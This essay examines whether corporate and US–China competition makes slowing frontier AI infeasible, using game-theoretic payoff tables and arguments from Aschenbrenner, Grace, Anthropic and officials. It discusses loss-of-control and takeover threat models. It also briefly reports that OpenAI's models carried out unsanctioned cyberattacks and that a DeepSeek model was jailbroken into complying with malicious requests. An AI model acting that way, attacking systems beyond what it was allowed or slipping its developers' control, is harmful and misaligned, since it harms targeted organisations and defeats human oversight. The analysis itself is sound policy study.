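# Does competition between companies and between countries make restraint on AI infeasible?

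## The objection and what it would have to show

Frontier AI is the most capable artificial intelligence at a given time, and the term also covers the handful of companies that build it. Some researchers, executives and legislators want these companies to practise restraint, which means choosing to develop or deploy AI more slowly or less fully than they could. They are concerned about dangers including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and people cannot stop or correct it. A common objection is that a company or country that holds back gives the lead to a competitor that does not, so holding back is futile and may be harmful.

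### The competitors in December 2026

The main American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, Google, and Elon Musk's xAI. Their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Tencent. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, puts China about six to seven months behind. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to improve its models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI answered that "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk wrote that Amodei was right, as the Financial Express reported in *We must slow the pace*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, also voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), and more than 1,300 computer scientists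 signed an open letter asking the American government to back an international effort on the tools needed for pacing.

Neither government has taken up the call. President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", and the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the warnings as fearmongering, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. In December Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", according to the Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. The Congress elected in November is more likely to act on AI than the last one, but Trump could veto any bill it passes, as the podcast host Rob Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*.

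### The company form and the national form

Applied to companies, the objection is that if a careful laboratory pauses, a careless one will reach advanced AI first. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, summarises a version by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which pressure for caution works best on people who are already cautious, so it would mostly discourage "the most friendly and careful AI capabilities companies" and leave the reckless ones ahead. OpenAI described similar competitive pressure in *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from the end of November 2026. It wrote that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and that it increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories keep comparable standards.

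Applied to countries instead of laboratories, the objection is that China will take the lead if the United States slows down. US House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium would lose America its competitive edge over China, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times that cites Reuters. Leavy (2026) makes the point in its headline, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Yet Amodei, who proposed that plan, accepts part of the argument, writing that not building the technology at all deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

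Companies in the same country share a government, so Congress could impose one limit on every American laboratory, and the careful ones would lose nothing to careless American competitors. No comparable authority governs both the United States and China. A law therefore answers much of the objection about competition between companies, but not the objection about competition between countries. Races can also involve both companies and states. For *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024) ran games in which people played out the development of advanced AI. They saw races between companies alone, between state-backed companies, and directly between states. Races between companies alone tended to appear when governments gave developers broad autonomy and ignored the risks.

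### Three claims in one

People who raise the objection usually make three claims together:

- Racing is the best choice whatever rivals do.
- No agreement to hold back could last.
- AI is worse in both respects than earlier rivalries.

Competition can lead governments and companies to race even when they would accept mutual restraint. A government might find it best to race if it acts alone, but still sign and keep a treaty that let it inspect its rival. Two companies might each prefer to stop if the other did, but race anyway because neither believes the other would stop.

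The claim about earlier rivalries usually compares AI with the nuclear arms race. ChinaTechNews' *The Complex Landscape of AI Development* (2026) reports two commentators who make it. One contrasts the military motives of the Cold War with the economic motives behind AI, and the other notes that corporations as well as states would have to agree. Both differences are real, but the article is a thin news summary and offers no evidence that either would prevent an agreement.

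### Two games that produce the same race

"The best choice whatever rivals do" has an exact meaning in game theory. The theory represents a conflict as a set of players, the choices open to them, and a number (the payoff) for how good each outcome is for each player. Grace describes a simple arms race in which two players, A and B, each decide whether to build a weapon. Building costs one unit. A player who builds while the other does not takes everything the other owns, worth ten units. Each cell below gives A's payoff and then B's.

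| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **A builds** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A gets 9 by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A gets −1 by building and −10 by holding back. Building is better for A in both cases, which makes it a dominant strategy, and B faces the same numbers. So both build and each gets −1, although each would have got 0 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Its only equilibrium is for both to build, since in any other outcome at least one player could gain by changing only their own choice.

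Grace then changes one rule. If anybody builds, there is now a 50 per cent chance of a disaster in which both players lose everything they own, and a lone builder takes the other's property only if the disaster does not happen. Averaging over the two possibilities gives these payoffs:

| Assurance game | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

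A still does better by building if B builds (−6 against −10), but now does better by holding back if B holds back (0 against −1). Neither choice is dominant, and the game has two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both build. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma.

Both players may end up building as fast as they can in either game, so an observer cannot tell which game two laboratories are in just by watching them race. The games differ in what A would do if it learned that B had really stopped. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would keep building and get 9. In the assurance game, A would stop too, but it would want good evidence first because it loses 10 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, A should hold back only if it thinks B is at least 80 per cent likely to do the same. Two players who both want to stop can therefore race for years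 because they distrust each other.

John Strand, who owns a computer security firm, told TechRadar that a slowdown by one side works only if that side expects "the other guy" to slow down as well. He meant this as a reason to doubt that calls for a slowdown would have any effect. But if each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, the race is an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and better information about rivals could end it.

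Which game fits AI depends largely on how dangerous the players think building is. Under Grace's rules, building is dominant while the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent. Between 45 and 90 per cent the players are in an assurance game, and above 90 per cent holding back is dominant. These figures are not estimates for AI, because they depend on payoffs that Grace acknowledges making up. If the players lost twenty units in a disaster instead of Grace's ten, building would stop being dominant at a 30 per cent chance.

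Researchers disagree about how to classify AI races. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, classifies races for capability as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between states to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma. They say states have a strategic reason to race only if such a system would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that war and loss of control are most likely under the same conditions.

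Some opponents of restraint may not be in either game. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. If they prefer mutual racing, and racing is also dominant, the game is called Deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses such payoffs for each round of its imitation race. Two players who both develop unsafely get 2 each, and two who both develop safely get 1 each. The race as a whole becomes a dilemma only because the risk of losing everything accumulates. Gao's remark about development fits Deadlock better than it fits a prisoner's dilemma. A government that thinks this way would turn down a slowdown even if its rival offered to join, because of its estimate of AI's risks and benefits rather than because of competition.

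### Whether an agreement could last

Even if racing is dominant, agreements need not fail, because the tables describe a single round and real rivals meet again. A player who cheats today can expect the other to race tomorrow. If both care enough about later rounds and notice cheating quickly, that prospect can keep them to an agreement without an enforcer. Fudenberg and Koh derive a result of this kind for two profit-seeking AI companies, where the threat of mutual racing later can give each a reason to go slowly now. They also find that going slowly is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress for longer, since a company that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds.

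Anyone who claims that no agreement could last has to show that cheating on AI would go unnoticed for too long, that a short period of cheating would gain too much, or that there would be no later round in which to retaliate. AI might differ most from ordinary commerce on the last point, if one developer could gain an advantage that its rivals could never reverse. An agreement would be easier to keep in an assurance game, because neither side would gain by breaking one it trusted the other to keep, but a false alarm could still restart the race.

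### "Infeasible" and "uniquely infeasible"

If competition makes restraint infeasible, we would expect rivals never to hold back from valuable or powerful technologies while still competing. One well-documented exception is enough to refute that as a general rule, but not to show that restraint is likely to succeed. To judge that, we need to know how often rivals in a comparable position held back, how long it lasted, and what they gave up.

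The claim that restraint on AI is "uniquely infeasible" is a comparison, so it needs different evidence from the general claim that competition makes restraint infeasible. It has to be shown that AI has more of the features that made restraint harder in past cases. A list of ways in which AI differs from uranium is not enough. If the problem is supposed to be the number of parties, for instance, then agreements among many parties should have failed more often than agreements between two. Somebody who accepts that states have given up nuclear weapons programmes, but says AI is different, has dropped the general claim and relies wholly on the comparison. Even a successful comparison might show only that restraint is harder for AI, not that it is infeasible.

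Grace lists technologies that people have slowed or avoided out of caution, including human cloning and the genetic modification of humans, which many countries barely pursue even though they never explicitly agreed to abstain. This is decent evidence that a technology's economic value does not mean that people will inevitably develop it, but it is weaker evidence about rivalry. No government feared that a neighbour's cloning programme would leave it defenceless within a few years, and the national form of the objection gets its strength from that kind of fear.

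### Holding back what, and on what terms

The objection is also stronger against some proposals than others. It is strongest against unilateral restraint, which means holding back whatever rivals do, because in both tables the player who holds back alone gets −10. Even then, its strength depends on the rival actually racing. In the assurance game, a player who held back first and could prove it might lead the other to hold back too.

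Conditional restraint means holding back only while certain facts about rivals hold. Amodei proposes something like this when he says that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over China. A country that follows such a rule never gives up first place if it measures the lead correctly and speeds up in time, so the objector has to argue that it would misjudge the lead or speed up too late. There is also a political difficulty. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* she warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI. Mutual restraint, or holding back by agreement, keeps a country from falling behind for as long as the agreement works, so its feasibility depends almost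 entirely on whether the agreement would last.

Whether restraint slows research or only delays release matters as much as its terms. Slowing research means, for example, limiting how much computing power companies may use or how far AI systems automate AI research. Delaying release means that a company keeps building but tests finished models for longer before making them public. ChinaTalk treats the two separately because a delayed release costs a company revenue while its internal capabilities grow as fast as before. A leader may also lose less ground by delaying release than expected, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have to wait for them.

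Abstaining altogether is the most demanding kind of restraint. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable" but asks for a slower pace in the same paragraph. These positions are consistent, because a leader can slow down for a while and stay ahead, but a rival that keeps going, however slowly, will eventually overtake a country that has stopped for good. His claim that stopping or pausing is undesirable is a separate objection. It rests partly on the benefits of AI and on his belief that people can build it safely, and proof that every rival would stop too would not answer either reason.

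## The case that restraint gives the lead to rivals

Most people who oppose slowing AI because of competition rely on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI will give whoever has it first a decisive economic and military advantage.
2. Rivals will keep going if the leader slows down.
3. A less careful or less free rival would put that advantage to worse use.
4. The more careful party should therefore stay ahead.

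In the national version of the argument, the careful party is the United States or democracies in general, and in the company version it is a laboratory that takes safety seriously. The argument can hold even if racing is dangerous. Some of its supporters think superintelligence is extremely dangerous and want the careful party in front for that reason.

### Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead

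Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on controlling superhuman AI at OpenAI, made an influential early argument that a country that holds back on AI gives the lead to its rivals. It appeared in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript from June 2024. He expected AI to match people at complex knowledge work as soon as 2027, and was raising an investment fund based on the same thesis, according to Lawfare. One chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, explains why he thinks America has to beat China.

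Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of scientists and engineers working day and night, so its owner could make a century of military progress in under ten years. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and might even let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could launch them. He thinks a lead of a few months might be enough if AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

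The Gulf War is good evidence of what happens when one army is decades ahead, but it doesn't show that a year's lead in AI would open such a gap. That depends on how quickly a country can turn new ideas into large numbers of tested weapons, and Aschenbrenner acknowledges that many things could slow this down.

Aschenbrenner thought China could catch up by building more power stations and data centres than America and stealing American methods. China had added about as much generating capacity in the previous decade as the United States has in total. He thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal the trained models too. But if China can steal each model as soon as it exists, building models faster does little to lengthen America's lead. Better security would help protect that lead however fast America builds, and it is what he most wants from the laboratories.

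Aschenbrenner fears a Chinese victory mainly because it could lead to permanent dictatorship. A ruler with millions of obedient robot police would no longer have to worry about the coups and rebellions that brought down earlier dictators. Aschenbrenner says he does not know what the right values are, so he wants a world that can still correct its mistakes.

Aschenbrenner also thinks caution depends on having a lead. A country two years ahead could stop for six months at a critical moment to check that its systems were under control, but a country two months ahead would probably keep racing. He calls a safety treaty "fanciful" while the race is close, because a government that understood the danger would also see how much it could gain by winning, and a few months of cheating could be enough to win. He says nuclear arms control in the 1980s was more stable because each side kept thousands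 of weapons, so a little cheating did not change the balance. He thinks that once America had clearly won, it could offer China safety rules, a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs.

So Aschenbrenner only opposes slowing down before the lead is large. Qian's worry that "get ahead first" never ends applies to this position, especially since a rival who expects to lose everything has every reason to keep the lead from growing.

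### Think tanks and officials

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026).

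The Alibaba example is decent evidence that a large Chinese company wants superintelligence, but weak evidence that it could get there first. Alibaba's $53 billion covers three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. In its statement, the institute did not ask America to stop alone, so Pethokoukis's reply does not address mutual restraint.

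AEI's *Stop the AI Pause* also argues that history gives reason to distrust mutual restraint, because the Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons and then raced ahead with developing them. This example supports the premise that rivals will not stop, but not the premise that they gain a decisive advantage, since the Soviet Union did not win the Cold War with its biological weapons.

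American officials made the same argument more bluntly in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" and that the defence budget would not save America (Bloomberg, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*). A week later he told a House committee that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this" (Yeni Safak, *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*). Trump said that whoever wins AI wins, and argued that winning would itself help deal with the risks (AP, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

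House Speaker Johnson feared that "China will overlap us" if Congress imposed limits on AI (TheWrap, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). But he said that if companies wanted to slow down voluntarily, "they should" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, also told the laboratories to go ahead with a slowdown and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" (WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026).

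This is hard to reconcile with the argument about China. If America's safety depends on its lead, a month lost to a voluntary slowdown is as dangerous as a month lost to a law. The officials could answer that companies can reverse their own decisions overnight, whereas Congress might take years to repeal a statute. That would be a reason to write a law that expires or that the president can suspend, rather than a reason to have no law.

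Bessent would instead hold AI companies liable for the harm their systems cause, which he called the best way to guarantee safety, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. Liability might also slow development, since a company that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to test for longer. So he seems to object less to slower development than to the government or the industry setting the pace.

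### What a country would be ahead in

Leavy thinks there are two ways to win the AI race: reaching superintelligence first, or producing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. Anybody can download and modify an open-weight model. He says China already leads in these models, with three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen in six months. He argues that Amodei's plan would threaten America's chances of winning this way too, because it calls for an owner who can withdraw a dangerous model, and nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

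Scott Alexander describes a third contest, over applying AI, in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He thinks China may accept being one or two years behind in models if it can put weaker ones into robots, drones and missile targeting sooner.

These distinctions affect how much restraint would help rivals. A limit on training stronger models would leave American companies and armed forces free to use the ones they have. If most of the advantage comes from adoption, slowing research would help rivals less than proponents of the argument assume, although a rule that delayed releases could help them more.

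### Anthropic's argument, for democracies and for itself

Anthropic has called for slower development but also accepts much of the case for a lead. Its policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argued that democracies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, and that tighter controls on chips and on the copying of American models could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. To illustrate the stakes, the paper used Anthropic's own Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. If a Chinese laboratory had built a similar model first, it argued, the Chinese government would have had it before anyone could repair the flaws.

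The paper offers some evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In tests by an American government centre, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures measure how easily people can misuse a model, not which country's developers would better control a system that acted on its own. The American record on such control is poor, since OpenAI's models carried out unsanctioned cyberattacks in 2026.

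Unlike Aschenbrenner and Trump, Anthropic expects a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line. If Anthropic is right, falling behind for a few months would be harmful but would not decide the outcome, which weakens the case against a short slowdown. However, it also expects militaries to put new AI abilities to use within weeks, so it does not think even a temporary gap would be harmless.

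For companies, the argument is that a laboratory has to build frontier systems to have much influence over their safety. Grace reports several forms of it: careful people can push AI companies towards safer choices from inside, work on capable systems teaches researchers how to make them safe, and safety research may be most useful just before a dangerous system exists. The 2028 paper comes close to this when it says that building a lead responsibly "augments our ability to influence AI safety in China and elsewhere", although the lead it discusses is mostly America's rather than Anthropic's.

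Mythos Preview shows how such influence can work. Anthropic released the model only to selected partners, and it helped Firefox fix more security bugs in a month than it had in all of 2025. FedScoop reported that the model's cyber risks also prompted Bessent and the chairman of the Federal Reserve to meet with the heads of large banks. A laboratory far behind the frontier could not have warned of those risks. But Anthropic had also built the model it was warning about, so the episode is better evidence that a leading company has influence than that its presence at the frontier makes the world safer.

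Another problem is that every laboratory can think of itself as the careful one. If three companies each believe that the other two are reckless, "better us than them" gives all three a reason to hurry, and they end up racing even though they all wanted to be careful. Chinese officials could use the same argument with the countries swapped. The argument is sound only for a party that really is more careful than its rivals, and neither companies nor governments are impartial judges of that.

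### Why pressure may favour the least careful

Alexander worries that pressure works best on companies that are already cautious. Suppose two laboratories are equally advanced, and critics persuade only the careful one to work at half speed. AI as a whole would advance more slowly, but the careless laboratory would reach dangerous systems first. The same could happen inside a company if its most worried researchers resigned and left the decisions to less worried colleagues.

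According to Grace's summary, Alexander extends the point to countries, arguing that pressure from people worried about safety would slow America more than other places, so the outcome would depend on somebody else's competence and values. In a later article, Alexander argues that safety measures will not make America lose the race, so he should not count as a current supporter of the argument about countries.

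Selection is a serious objection to voluntary restraint, but not to a law that also binds careless laboratories. Some of the other measures Grace lists, such as limiting the supply of computing power, would affect careless laboratories too. Johnson and Sacks tell worried companies to slow down if they like, but oppose a law that would slow the others. This advice looks odd because it recommends the form of restraint most likely to put the least careful company in front.

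Even for voluntary restraint, the strength of the objection depends on how far behind the careless developer is and how much more dangerous its systems would be. A careful laboratory with a year's lead could slow down for some months and still be first. If nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence, it may matter little which laboratory builds it.

### Facts, values and the chance of catastrophe

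People often present the whole argument as a matter of hard-headed realism, but only part of it is about facts.

| Claim | Question of fact | Question of value |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives a decisive advantage | How fast would a lead in AI turn into weapons and wealth? | None |
| Rivals will not stop | How close is China, and is it racing to superintelligence? | None |
| A rival would use AI worse | What would it do with the advantage? | How much worse would that be than an American victory? |
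| The careful party should stay ahead | How much does racing raise the chance of catastrophe? | How much of that risk is worth taking to keep the rival from winning? |

Suppose a slowdown would make a catastrophe 5 percentage points less likely and a Chinese victory 20 points more likely. The slowdown is then worthwhile only if the catastrophe would be more than four times as bad as a Chinese victory, with both measured against a safe American victory. Somebody who thinks the catastrophe would kill everyone may easily accept that. Bessent's remark that there would be "no day after tomorrow" implies that a Chinese victory would be about as bad as a catastrophe, in which case the slowdown is not worthwhile. The two could therefore disagree about the slowdown even if they agreed on every fact about Chinese chips.

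Some opponents of restraint doubt that a catastrophe is likely. Trump said that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", and that AI would do far more good than harm. In *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake*, Castro (2025) called today's systems "powerful tools, not autonomous threats" and preferred audits and incident monitoring to a ban. Their opposition to restraint is consistent with their view of the risk. If the total chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent, the slowdown in the example can remove at most one percentage point of risk, and a catastrophe would have to be more than twenty times as bad as a Chinese victory to justify the slowdown.

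Better information about China would not change these people's minds, because their view rests mainly on a low estimate of the danger. Evidence about AI itself could change that estimate. Castro wrote in December 2025, months before OpenAI's models attacked other organisations' computers without permission. Those attacks were far from a global catastrophe, but they make it harder to claim that AI systems pose no threat of their own.

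## The case that winning the race may itself be a disaster

The argument for staying ahead assumes that whoever builds advanced AI first will control it. If nobody can control it, the first country or company to build it may lose as much as everyone else. Grace models this possibility with simple games in which building advanced AI can destroy both players. Other critics argue that the beliefs of people who want to race are themselves reasons not to.

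### How the chance of catastrophe changes the game

In Grace's arms race, which is the prisoner's dilemma introduced earlier, building never causes a catastrophe. In her mixed game, which is the assurance game introduced earlier, building has a 50 per cent chance of causing one, and in her suicide race it always does. The last row of the table extends her payoffs to any probability p that building causes a catastrophe. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

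| Game | Chance of catastrophe | Neither builds | Only A builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | 0, 0 | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |
| Suicide race | 1 | 0, 0 | −11, −10 | −11, −11 |
| Mixed game | 0.5 | 0, 0 | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |
| General case | p | 0, 0 | 9 − 20p, −10 | −1 − 10p, −1 − 10p |

In a two-player model, building lowers a player's payoff by 1, and a catastrophe occurs with probability p if anyone builds. A lone builder takes 10 from the rival if there is no catastrophe and loses 10 if there is, for an expected payoff of 9 − 20p. If both build, neither takes anything from the other, so each has an expected payoff of −1 − 10p. A player who holds back while the other builds loses 10 either way, to the rival or to the catastrophe.

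The earlier thresholds of 45 and 90 per cent follow from these payoffs. If B holds back, A gains by building only when 9 − 20p is above 0, which means p is below 0.45. If B builds, A does better by building too only when −1 − 10p is above −10, which means p is below 0.9. Someone who thinks powerful AI means almost certain death puts p above both thresholds, and so has no reason to build it just because others might.

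Few researchers are that pessimistic. Grace reported in TIME in 2023 that nearly half of the more than 550 researchers she surveyed in 2022 gave at least a 10 per cent chance that high-level machine intelligence would have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction. Under her payoffs, both players should build if the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent. But those payoffs make extinction no worse than losing to a rival. At the same 10 per cent chance, building alone stops being worthwhile once a catastrophe is more than eight times as bad as losing, which is a loss of more than 80 units. Many people would say that extinction is far worse than that.

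### When the rival builds anyway

Making the catastrophe worse lowers the first threshold but not the second. Suppose a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000 units instead of 10. Building alone then stops being worthwhile once the chance of catastrophe reaches just under 1 per cent. But if the rival is going to build, building too is still the better choice until the chance reaches 90 per cent. In Grace's games a catastrophe is as likely with one builder as with two, so a player who expects the rival to build cannot reduce the danger by staying out, and the size of the loss does not affect the choice.

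This makes the simple game more favorable to racing than it appears. A second racer could easily add to the danger, because each developer might skip tests to stay ahead of the other, and because two projects mean two chances to lose control. In her TIME essay, Grace mentions this as one of the things simple models leave out. She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint, thinking that he can sprint more carefully than Bob and that Bob might go anyway.

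To include the added danger, let p₁ be the chance of catastrophe if only the rival builds, and p₂ the chance if both do. Let c be the cost of building, L the loss if the rival wins, and D the loss from a catastrophe. Staying out has an expected cost of (1 − p₁)L + p₁D. Joining costs c + p₂D, if the two sides would otherwise finish level. Joining therefore pays only if:

(1 − p₁)L > c + (p₂ − p₁)D

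Suppose that a second racer raises the chance of catastrophe from 30 to 50 per cent, that building is a loss of 1, and that a rival's victory is a loss of 10. Joining the race then avoids an expected loss of 7, because a rival racing alone has a 70 per cent chance of winning without a catastrophe. Joining also adds an expected loss of 1 plus a fifth of the loss from a catastrophe. If a catastrophe is a loss of 10, joining adds 3 and is the better choice. If a catastrophe is a loss of 100, joining adds 21 and it is better to stay out, even though the rival is certain to build. The choice changes when a catastrophe is a loss of 30, three times the loss from the rival's victory.

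So "they will build it anyway" is not enough to justify racing. Anyone who makes that argument also has to say how much danger a second racer adds and how much worse a catastrophe would be than losing. The numbers here are invented, and nobody has measured p₁ or p₂ for AI. Roussel and colleagues have since examined more formally whether self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

### Safety work that also protects the rival

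Players in these games can only build or hold back, but a real developer can also work on making AI safer. Grace made a spreadsheet model in which two players divide their effort between safety and capabilities. More work on capabilities improves a player's chance of finishing first. Each player's safety depends on its own safety work plus some fraction of the other's.

She then chose numbers that seem to favour racing. An AI system that does not share its developers' goals has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and a further 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts all its effort into capabilities and is somewhat more likely to misuse a victory, with a 5 per cent chance of spoiling the outcome even if its AI is safe. A player who races as hard as the rival has an even chance of winning, while one who works only on safety has none.

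The best choice in this model is still to work only on safety. This result depends heavily on the assumption that half of a player's safety work also helps the rival. A player who gives up the race to work on safety brings the rival halfway to full safety, which is worth more than an even chance of winning with an unsafe system. If none of the work helped the rival, a player who worked only on safety would certainly lose without making anyone safer.

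The assumption that half of a developer's safety work benefits its rival may be too generous for a real race. A rival can use published research, but a hurried developer might not take the time to apply it, and governments that treat AI as a weapon might keep safety methods secret. Grace acknowledges that her models are probably not very good and that the answer changes with many plausible inputs. Still, the example shows that a small risk of doom and a rival racing at full speed are not enough to make racing the best choice.

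### Racing towards a Trojan horse

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) replies to people who often object that companies and governments are plainly racing. She says this describes their behaviour but leaves open whether racing serves them. She imagines chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, where they are certainly playing chess but have chosen a poor way to win anything.

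Her main image is of several cities, each struggling to pull a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies pull in theirs. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. A city that sees its neighbours pulling in a horse learns something about what the neighbours believe, but very little about what is inside.

People use the race to justify imposing risks on others and to dismiss attempts at coordination. Both arguments hold only if racing is in the racers' interests. If the racers are mistaken about that, explaining the mistake might change what they do.

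If a government expects a rival's AI to escape control and harm everyone, its own caution protects it less than the Trojan horse image suggests. Soldiers hidden in a neighbour's horse would attack the neighbour first, so a city that refused its own horse might be safe. In Grace's games, however, a catastrophe also destroys the player who held back.

### Turning the argument for racing against itself

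Many advocates of an American race to superintelligence believe that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act mainly to protect their own survival. Without defending either belief, Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that anyone who holds both should expect three dangers.

The first is war. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, China would have good reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for America to avoid much of this risk:

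- **China does not understand what superintelligence could do.** In that case China is not racing to build it, and America has no reason to hurry.
- **America hides its progress.** This would be hard, because the project would need enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity, and spies might get in.
- **China thinks it can win.** The race must then be close, so America would not have the comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner wants to spend on safety.

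The second danger is loss of control. A decisive advantage probably requires very rapid improvement in AI, because gradual improvement would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. Rapid improvement also gives developers little time to check whether their methods of control still work on much stronger systems. Katzke and Futerman claim only that loss of control is more likely, and more harmful, if the advocates of racing are right about what superintelligence can do. They take no position on how likely it is overall.

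The third danger is that a few people who controlled a system capable of defeating China could probably also use it to overpower the rest of the American government. They would have built it quickly and in secret, without much oversight. This undermines the main reason many people give for wanting an American victory, which is that it would protect democracy.

The danger of war is the most doubtful of the three. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI systems were clearly and rapidly improving themselves. They also point out that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on an American government that wants to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little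 sign that the Trump administration wants to.

Even if all three dangers are real, a government may still decide to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which America thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds it. If America holds back, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese domination. America considers these outcomes equally bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will choose the 10 per cent risk, although building endangers all of humanity.

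That choice would change if an agreement reduced the chance of China building to below 10 per cent, or if the 20 per cent were entirely a risk of Chinese domination and America considered extinction more than twice as bad. Katzke and Futerman therefore favour an agreement with inspections. They argue that the inspections need not be perfect, because the worse a race would be, the less certain each side has to be that the other is complying. In Grace's mixed game, a player needs 80 per cent confidence before holding back, but would need only 8 per cent if a catastrophe meant losing 100 units instead of 10.

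### Doubts about the prize

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also begin by accepting most of what advocates of racing believe. They ask whether it is in a country's own interest to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at least as good as the most capable people at every kind of intellectual work.

They argue that advocates underestimate the dangers because they focus on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend. Solving alignment would not stop a dictator from misusing an obedient system, a frightened rival from starting a war, or people from gradually handing over power to AI because each company or government feels it has to keep up. Dealing with those problems takes laws, treaties and new institutions, which are harder to speed up than research.

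Racing also leaves less time for alignment research. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a stronger one replaces it. Many of them work on tests for dangerous abilities, and those tests are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question whether the winner would dominate everyone else. They imagine AI progress as numbered levels. A country at level 30 might easily defeat one at level 15, but reaching level 30 first would matter much less if the rival was already at level 29. They also think a lead may be hard to keep. They judge that AI companies cannot yet stop a determined government from stealing their models, and a country that is falling behind could sabotage the leader's data centres.

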